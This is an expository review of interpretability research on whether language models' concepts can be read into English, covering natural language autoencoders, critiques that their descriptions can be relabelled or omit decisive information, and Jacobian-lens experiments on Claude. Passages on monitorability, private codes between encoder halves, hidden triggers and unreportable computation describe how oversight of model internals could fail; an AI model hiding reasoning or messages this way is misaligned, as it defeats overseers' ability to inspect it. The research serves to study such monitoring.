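The main reason to expect a large overlap is that language models learn from text that people wrote. A model that predicts that text well has to capture what shaped it, and much of that was the writers' concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept this too.

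Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turned the idea into an identifiability theorem, which states when observed data are enough to recover the hidden variables that produced them. They suppose that hidden concepts c generate both a context x and the next token y. Under their assumptions, the model's final activation for the context is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b.

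The brackets contain one entry for every possible combination of the concepts' values, A is a fixed table of weights, and b is a constant.

Suppose the only concept is the weather, which is either rain or sun. After a passage about grey clouds, the chance of rain is 0.8, so the entries are log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61. If one row of A has the weights 1 and −1, the corresponding number in the activation is 1.39, leaving out the constant. After a passage about a blue sky, the chance of rain is 0.1 and the number is −2.20. The number increases with the probability of rain, so a simple probe could read the concept from it.

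The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The concepts take separate values, such as "sports" or "politics", and account for everything that connects the context to the next token.
- The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts' values.
- The vocabulary contains enough tokens with sufficiently different weights in the model's last layer.
- Switching between these tokens changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly, and the probabilities stay well behaved.
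- Training is ideal, with enough data and a flexible enough network for the model's predictions to match the true probabilities.

Liu and colleagues call most of these conditions mild, but no real model meets the last one exactly, and a subtle or ambiguous text may leave a lot of doubt about what its writer had in mind. The activation is also a mixture that may be impossible to separate, because 27 yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, while an activation has only a few thousand numbers.

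More importantly, the theorem does not require the hidden variables to be human-interpretable, although Liu and colleagues describe them that way. Suppose an illness that doctors have not yet named slightly changes how people order their words. It would be one of the causes of the text, and a model might recover it. The theorem therefore supports the view that models learn what produced their training text, which would include many human concepts and perhaps also influences on writers that nobody has noticed. It covers only the final activation, so it does not show what concepts a model uses earlier in its computation.

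Experiments gave the theorem some support. For 27 concepts defined by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as gender, the directions between the paired words matched the classifiers for the same concepts, as the theorem predicts. Sparse autoencoders did less well. For each concept, the researchers picked the feature that correlated best with the classifier's estimate, and the average correlation was below 0.8 for all four types of autoencoder. If autoencoders can't cleanly isolate 27 concepts that people already have, many features without a clear name are probably blurred versions of human concepts.

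Neither Pierucci and colleagues nor any of the autoencoder studies reports a confirmed concept that only machines have. Pierucci's examples are all hypothetical, and some would be easy to describe once found. One, the "echoid", would make distant words more likely to share a spelling feature. The closest real cases so far are AlphaZero's chess ideas, which grandmasters could partly learn.

The argument from human text is weaker for systems that learn from something else. An electronic nose learns from the combined responses of an array of gas sensors, and people have few words for smells. Training on a reward can also change how a system uses human language. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which agents learned to communicate in a human language and then trained on a reward that didn't depend on language. Their messages drifted from ordinary usage but stayed useful to the agents.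 Researchers would still have to check whether the agents had acquired new concepts or only a new code for old ones.

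## Translating a model's activations into English

A sparse autoencoder learns features that people must then name. In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that uses English from the start. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check what an activation encodes, so Anthropic counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

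### How the two copies work

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied the method to three Claude models, at a layer about two thirds of the way through each network.

1. The verbalizer is a full copy of the model. It receives a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, with the activation h in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description z of a few short passages.
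2. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z, and a learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate, ĥ.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|².

The reconstructor learns from these errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely.

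This loss does not favour readable text, so the researchers made two additions to keep the descriptions in English. First, they gave both copies a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts cut off at random points and listed what a model would be thinking about at each cut. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the name of the dynasty needed completing. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cuts, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone gave a fraction of variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4.

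The other addition is a penalty on drifting away from the style of the warm start. If the verbalizer gives a token the probability p, and gave it p₀ after the warm start, the penalty is proportional to

sum over all tokens of p × log(p / p₀).

If the probabilities of two words change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.37, and if nothing changes, it is zero. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. With both additions, the fraction of variance explained reached 0.6 to 0.8, and the text got worse but stayed readable.

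The researchers also looked for a hidden code in the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstruction doesn't depend much on exact wording.

Many of the details are false, however. One description named a chronicle that does not appear in the Korean passage. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, especially those that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

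### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

The researchers tested whether the descriptions capture anything the model uses by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of the model's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written any of the second line.

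The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations, and the researchers took the difference between these, Δ. They then added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α|h| × Δ / |Δ|,

where α sets the strength of the change. Using the difference removes whatever the two rebuilt activations have in common, including errors they share.

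The edit worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Once α reached 0.5, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", but fewer than 80 percent of its lines ended with "mouse" or "house", and some were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6. In the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at a layer where earlier work had located the plan for the rhyme.

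Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might just make "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A further experiment reduces this worry. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than after adding a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the new goal, so it seems to have changed something the model used to choose its answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

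Descriptions of activations have also helped researchers find a fault in training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

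### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the reconstruction score only to the extent that the edit changed the rebuilt activation.

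Their other example comes from a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In earlier work, researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. The two phrases would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only Texas.

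Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the poem. They reply that the evidence of what the state did came from the poem, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a word that picked out the same state but described it wrongly. They also suggest using the same procedure as a routine check. If editing a clause leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged, the score gives that clause no support. If the activation changes, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the clause implies.

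This objection is right about the score, but the Texas example is more about understanding by mechanism than about translation. If an activation represents Texas, "the Lone Star State" is a good translation of it, even though it leaves out how the model uses the activation. A stronger objection would be that the score can't show whether the words have their usual meanings.

### Swapping the words

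Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves this. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible description with a different one and never gives two descriptions the same replacement. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. Since

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z),

where AR is the original reconstructor, every rebuilt activation is the same as before, and so is every score based on the reconstruction.

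For example, a tiny model might have the activation (1, 0) after processing a text about a rainy day and (0, 1) after one about a sunny day.

| Activation | Original word | Word after the swap | Rebuilt activation in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), rainy text | "rain" | "sun" | (0.9, 0.1) |
| (0, 1), sunny text | "sun" | "rain" | (0.2, 0.8) |

The squared errors are 0.02 and 0.08, which average 0.05. Always guessing the mean activation, (0.5, 0.5), would give an average squared error of 0.5, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9. Swapping the two words leaves this fraction unchanged, but a person who takes the words at face value goes from being right every time to being wrong every time.

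The relabelling resembles Quine's permutation of referents, in which names and predicates shift together and every true sentence stays true. Here the writer and the reader shift together and every error stays the same, so the change doesn't affect the score. Anyone who looks at the rainy text can still see that "sun" is wrong, whereas Quine's permutation fits everything that speakers say and do. Relabelling is a more serious problem for claims about the model's own processing, because there is no text to compare them with.

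In practice, the warm start and the penalty tie the descriptions to ordinary English. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much depends on the warm start by using false summaries written by Claude. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. The autoencoder that started from such summaries explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a normal one. A judge found 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one. The normal one's figure had been 21 percent after the warm start, before training on reconstruction lowered it.

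Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, so this was not a pure relabelling. Those correct quotations may explain much of the score. An autoencoder that learned only from the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67. Zhang and Turner used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and little training data. They note that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, but was far more accurate, with 64 percent of its claims about themes and 24 percent of its claims about details judged plausible.

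Genuine private codes have appeared in an artificial setting. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on stories made from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on some false words. An independently trained reconstructor mostly ignored these words but still used the true ones, so the false words were a convention between the two halves of the autoencoder. In one case, they took the place of a fact that the model had not yet read.

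Dingeto tested a released autoencoder of Qwen2.5-7B and found that changing a specific claim to a false alternative affected the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test was not very sensitive. Paraphrasing did little harm, but hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the general subject accounts for most of the score.

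### Telling a true account from a close rival

The score can't show whether people can rely on the words, so Denamganaï tested this directly, using released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. The test used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of aspects such as the topic. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account, changing one or two claims, for instance from a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the description of a single activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that fitted it best.

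The basic score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, which would be 0.5 for guessing. But the rivals are all edits of the true account, so a reader might spot the odd one out without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with a description from a different conversation, called the result the floor, and calculated

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

For Qwen the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 / 0.437, or 12 percent.

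| What the reader was given | Gain for Qwen2.5-7B | Gain for Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the activation | 12% | 26% |
| The same, with the true account reworded | 12.5% | 25% |
| Transcript of the conversation | 99.7% | 100% |

Rewording the true account lowered the transcript reader's gain for Qwen only to 92 percent. Readers of the descriptions did much better when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. DeepSeek then scored 0.857 for Qwen, against a floor of about 0.5. The descriptions are good enough to identify the conversation an activation came from, but they preserve few of the details that distinguish a true account of that conversation from a similar false one.

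A private code does not explain this, because Gemma's reconstructor separated true from false accounts using Qwen's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's descriptions did seem to contain some private conventions, since Gemma's reconstructor got more from them than Qwen's did, at least before the true account was reworded.

The missing details may not have been in the activation. It is the model's state at one token, and the model doesn't need to store a whole conversation there because attention can retrieve earlier parts when they are needed. A linear probe on Qwen's activations also gained only 17 percent, and 5 percent after rewording. So a low score here is weak evidence that anything was hard to put into English.

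Another of Denamganaï's experiments comes closer to showing a failure of translation. The models answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Denamganaï also asked the questions without the hint, to separate cases where the hint changed the answer from cases where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. A probe could distinguish these cases moderately well from the activation just before the answer. It scored 0.72 and 0.73 on two sets of questions for Qwen and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

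A description can leave out information that is present in the activation and easy to say in English, such as "the hint changed the answer." The probe may have relied on something related, such as how sure the model was, but the descriptions gave readers little help with that either. The hint might also have appeared in descriptions of other tokens.

### New tests and a better recipe

Descriptions of a model's activations can bring out information that the model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question they used, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The descriptions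 seem to have put information the model had already extracted from the text into a form it could use, since they can't have added facts about the writer that weren't in the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried four changes to the method:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, because some information is clearer at other depths.
- It also receives a weighted mixture of the activations at earlier tokens.
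- In a short final stage of training, a judge rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones.
- Separately, the autoencoder learns to describe averages over as many as 256 tokens, which makes long texts cheaper to cover.

Combining the first three improved most test results, and using the judge made claims about the text considerably more accurate. When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which made them less likely to be wrong.

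Beyond a certain point, longer training can improve reconstruction while making the descriptions less informative. All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at showing the period of a book and at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without writing out any steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions lose details that help little with reconstruction and gain others that help more.

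The best evidence that the words keep their ordinary meanings comes from word analogies. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations for single words in four models. For "man is to woman as king is to queen", they calculated

h(woman) + h(king) − h(man)

and gave the result to the verbalizer, which had only ever trained on single activations. Across about 30,000 analogies, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions contained the target word, "queen" in this example. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

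Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words contained the target even more often, in 91 to 95 percent of cases. In analogies where the activation for "king" alone never produced the target, the combination still did so 77 to 82 percent of the time. These results count against the possibility that the verbalizer started from "king" and drifted to a related word. A verbalizer with arbitrarily relabelled words would fail this test, whatever its reconstruction score. The words came from a standard list that includes capitals, currencies and verb forms, so the result shows that the method translates familiar concepts well, but not how it handles unfamiliar ones.

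### How much a good reconstruction shows

Suppose a model has the machine-only concept that Pierucci and colleagues imagine, a state that responds to deceptive promises, deceptive cadences in music and late branches in programs. The model reads a story in which a character breaks a promise, and the verbalizer writes, "A character has just broken a promise." The reconstructor is a copy of the model's earlier layers, so reading this sentence may activate the same state in it. The reconstruction would then be very accurate, even though the description never mentioned the concept, which has no English word.

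This seems a real possibility, because the descriptions often summarise or quote the text. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that the released autoencoders largely summarise. A high score therefore shows that English was enough to put another copy of the model into a similar state, but not that English can express what the state represents. Similarly, a recipe can let a cook reproduce a flavour that neither the cook nor the recipe's author could describe.

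The 20 to 40 percent of the variance that reconstruction misses is equally hard to interpret. Some of it may have no human expression, and some may be detail that doesn't fit in a description of under 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that there may be "unverbalizable" information, such as a hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't name. Because the verbalizer always produces English, it would probably describe the nearest human theme if a concept had no English equivalent.

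The method therefore gives partial understanding by translation, most reliably for broad themes and common words. Editing a description and adding the resulting difference to the model's activations also gives some understanding by prediction, as the rhyme showed. The method does not explain the mechanism, because the verbalizer is itself a large network that nobody has explained. To look for machine-only concepts, researchers could subtract the rebuilt activation from the real one and examine the remainder. They could then apply Pierucci and colleagues' tests to any part of it that longer and better descriptions failed to capture.

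## Fluent speech without the concepts a model can report

A natural language autoencoder is meant to describe a whole activation. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked instead for the part of an activation that a model is ready to put into words. They tested which of Claude's abilities depend on that part and found that much of Claude's fluent writing does not.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

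The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is the simplest way to read an activation as words. It takes an activation h from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

scores = W_U × norm(h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers arrange information differently, so the top words there are often nonsense.

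The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Here the inputs are the activation at layer l and position t, and the outputs are the final activation at the same position or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for 1,000 short texts and took the average:

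J_l = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t.

They then applied the average to an activation before converting it into scores:

scores = W_U × norm(J_l × h_l).

Sorting the scores gives the ranked word list that picked out "spider" in the question about legs. In any one text, changing an activation might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts keeps the effects that generally make the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later.

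Suppose an activation has two numbers, and W_U takes the score for "legs" from the first and the score for "spider" from the second. A middle layer contains (3, 1). Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens gives "legs" 3 and "spider" 1. But suppose that, on average, adding 1 to the first number at this layer adds 0.1 to the final score for "legs" and 0.9 to the score for "spider", while adding 1 to the second number adds 0.5 and 0.2. The J-lens then gives

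legs: 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8,

spider: 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9.

The blog article *J-Space* (2026) compares the J-lens and the logit lens on Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens shows "spider" among the top words only after layer 26.

Another method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the J-lens does, but tends to miss the intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of a planet, the tuned lens showed the answer, "red", from the layer where the J-lens began to give readable words, and "red" displaced the intermediate step, "Mars".

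### A few words at a time

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so free combinations of these directions could typically produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at once, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all activations of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a at least 0,

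where the v's are any k of the word directions. They usually set k to 25 or less, because about 25 directions were meaningfully active at a time.

The J-space is not a subspace. Suppose the activations are points on a plane and the three word directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. A subspace containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) would also contain the point halfway between them, (1, 1), but the J-space contains only the first two. If k is 2, the J-space fills the whole plane. Which activations are in the J-space therefore depends on k, and Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of k somewhat arbitrary.

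An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space. With k = 1, the component of (3, 1) is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). In Claude, the J-space component never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that a small part of an activation can have a large effect, so the 10 percent figure doesn't mean that the component holds a tenth of the information.

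In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into its J-space component, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space components of two items put the swapped-in item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 percent.

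Twenty-five active words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words appear together. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the listed words were unrelated, only about six were present at once across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

### Changing Spanish to French

To swap two words, the researchers measure how much of each word's direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. If the directions for "Spanish" and "French" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (4, 1, 7) would become (1, 4, 7). The third number, which might represent something else, stays the same. Real word directions are not at right angles, so the calculation first separates the two words' contributions.

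Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language and made this swap while the model processed the question about it.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
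| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question almost every time and had little effect on the last two tasks. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all six, so, as with probes, finding a concept did not mean that the model was using it.

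The model may have continued in Spanish because the swap did not change the activations for the passage itself, where every word was evidence of the language. Another experiment reduces this worry because the researchers made the swap at every position. They showed Claude text with lines of a fixed width, which it can continue with line breaks in roughly the right places. This requires tracking the number of characters, yet the lens showed no numbers. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break.

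When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered "46". After the swap, it answered "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The same information can therefore guide the model's writing without entering the J-space, and enter it when the model is asked about that information.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how people can pay attention to something they normally do automatically. Gurnee and colleagues call a task automatic if the model can do it without the J-space. This definition is for experiments, and some tasks that meet it may not seem automatic to a person.

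### Suppressing the J-space

A swap changes one concept, so the researchers also suppressed many at once. At every token, they found the ten most active word directions and removed the activation's component along each. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to output, since they wanted to disrupt silent reasoning rather than stop the model from saying a particular word. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

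Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally gives correct answers to almost all questions that require an unstated intermediate step, but heavy suppression reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Its next-token predictions in ordinary text mostly changed much less. Where they did change, the writing stayed fluent but no longer reflected something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist after whom a species was named.

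The full test covered 14 tasks, including these:

| Little or no loss, even under heavy suppression | Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | Trivia questions without options |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising a passage |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating |
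| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a cipher that shifts letters |
| | Questions with an unstated intermediate step |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. But on trivia questions, Claude often failed when it had to supply the fact itself, though it could still choose the fact from a list or find it in a passage. The distinction between recall and reasoning therefore doesn't fully explain which abilities survive.

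The summary also overstates the experiment by saying it deleted the J-space entirely. The researchers removed ten directions per token, while about 25 are usually active, and left in place the words Claude was about to say. The remaining directions may have supported some of the fluent writing.

Claude's performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't have to hold a step in the J-space once it has written it down. If so, a chain of thought can partly substitute for the reportable part of an activation.

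Another experiment followed a suggestion by Dehaene and Naccache to test whether Claude could deliberately avoid an obvious response. In one example, Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Suppressing "France" in the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Suppressing the word in later layers made Claude less likely to say it in either case, which suggests that the same word can play different roles at different depths.

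### What the model cannot report

These experiments suggest that much fluent output depends on processing that the model cannot report, but they don't show that this processing uses concepts humans lack. The language of a passage and the length of a line are human concepts, whether or not the model can report how it uses them.

Many features outside the J-space are just as ordinary. Gurnee and colleagues examined the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that, excluding those that simply trigger the next token, no more than about 15 percent at any layer were closely tied to a few words in the lens. The others included a feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the variable in a loop that counts down, both of which people can easily describe.

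In an informal test, Viswanath changed a model's activations by adding only the part of a concept that lies outside the J-space. The model never named the concept when asked, but a natural language autoencoder named it almost every time. Content that a model cannot report may therefore still have an English name.

While Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, and replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70. The lens also showed "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" also produced 70. But replacing the 4 or the 17 with another number had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to have taken place outside the J-space. The model can report the subtotal but not how it got it, which fits the mismatch between how Claude adds and the method it reports.

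Human introspection has a similar limitation. Dehaene and Naccache note that it works mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking, and that people often invent explanations for the rest of their thinking. They suspect the J-space is limited in the same way, but say this needs more evidence.

The other 90 percent or more of the variance could still contain concepts that only machines have. The researchers could test only properties they could already name. If a concept had no name, the J-lens would probably show the closest available words, as would a natural language autoencoder.

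### Noisy readings and missing words

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing the model could report, or the average the J-lens uses may be inaccurate for layers so far from the output. Even in later layers, the J-lens's top words sometimes make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these cases are noise, concepts that need several tokens, or real content they fail to recognise.

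A swap that has no effect is also hard to interpret. In a test with several kinds of words, swapping one country for another gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words at normal strength never did. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it might represent them in directions that don't match the lens's number words. The same doubt applies to tasks that appear automatic.

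Later work has partly clarified what the lens measures. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that the lens mixes an activation's effects on nearby tokens with the broader effects of a few positions, so a word may be listed because it is about to appear in the text, not because it is part of any reasoning. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that, in open models, the lens was better than other linear methods at identifying properties that change slowly and affect the output.

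Replications have had mixed results. A commentary by Neel Nanda, published by Anthropic, includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model, while *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues did not settle whether small models have a comparable J-space.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) extended the J-lens to concepts of more than one token. Its example is a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, which a model should complete with "event horizon". The intermediate concept is "black hole", but the original J-lens can show only "black", which doesn't distinguish a black hole from black coffee. In Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked "black" eighth.

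The Concept Lens method first gives the model the original sentence and a word from the J-lens, such as "black", and asks it for phrases that begin with that word. It then puts each phrase into a prompt that asks the model to remember the phrase, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. The activations at the unrelated sentence provide a direction for the whole phrase. The method compares each phrase's direction with the original activation, and "black hole" ranked first.

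The researchers tested this on 2,400 sentences and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. With the J-lens, the right phrase was among the top ten for 36.6 percent of the sentences. The figure was 54.5 percent with a related method, the R-lens, and 21.7 percent with an earlier extension by Gurnee and colleagues, which uses a fixed list of words and phrases. Swapping the new directions also shifted the models' answers towards those that fit the replacement phrase.

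When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of the sentences, depending on the model and lens, compared with 23 to 62 percent when the method had to generate the phrase itself. In many of the failures, then, the activation matched a human concept well, but the concept's name was not among the candidates. The sentences were all built around concepts that have names, however, so the test could not show what happens with an alien concept that no phrase describes.
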